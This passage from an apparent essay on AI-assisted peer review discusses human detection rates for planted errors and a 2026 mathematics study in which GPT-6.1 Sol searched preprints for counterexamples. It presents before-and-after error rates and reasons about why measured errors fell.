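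The human reviewers' 27% detection rate can't serve as a baseline for other experiments. ProReviewer had the same detection rate on Dycke and Gurevych's damaged papers, but those were different errors in a different field, so the match doesn't show that ProReviewer performs like a human. The errors in the trial were also mostly textbook faults. We don't have a figure for how often people notice that a paper's conclusion doesn't follow from its results when the fault has no familiar name. If human reviewers miss most such faults, a critic that catches a third of them could improve on ordinary peer review.

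### Fewer errors in new mathematics papers

*AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026) describes a mathematics study that offers some evidence about what happens when many authors start using AI checks. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from preprints and searched for counterexamples, and the researchers had each counterexample verified and classified by severity. A valid counterexample proves that a theorem is false, which a reviewer's opinion can't do, but this method won't detect a faulty proof of a true theorem.

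| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case, where the intent is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 papers in the earlier period and 2 in the later one. If the true rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The fall in minor errors involves many more papers and is unlikely to be due to chance.

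Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. His second explanation is that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument.

Over a quarter of preprints in the later period acknowledged using AI. If only a quarter of authors had run a perfect check, the rate of major errors would have fallen to about 4.5%, or six papers in 137. The actual count was two, which isn't far from six with numbers this small. But minor errors fell by nearly half, which would require perfect checks on about half of all papers. Authors' checks can explain the whole fall only if many authors used AI without saying so. That is quite possible, since someone who used AI only to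 look for mistakes may not think it worth mentioning.

Even if authors' checks explain the whole drop in counted errors, the papers have probably improved less than the counts suggest. Authors who check their drafts with GPT-6.1 Sol or a similar model remove the errors that such a model can find, and the study counted only those errors. Suppose 10% of papers originally had a major error and the model could find the error in 60% of those papers. If authors then removed three quarters of these detectable errors, the measured rate would drop from 6% to 1.5%, but the true rate only from 10% to 5.5%.
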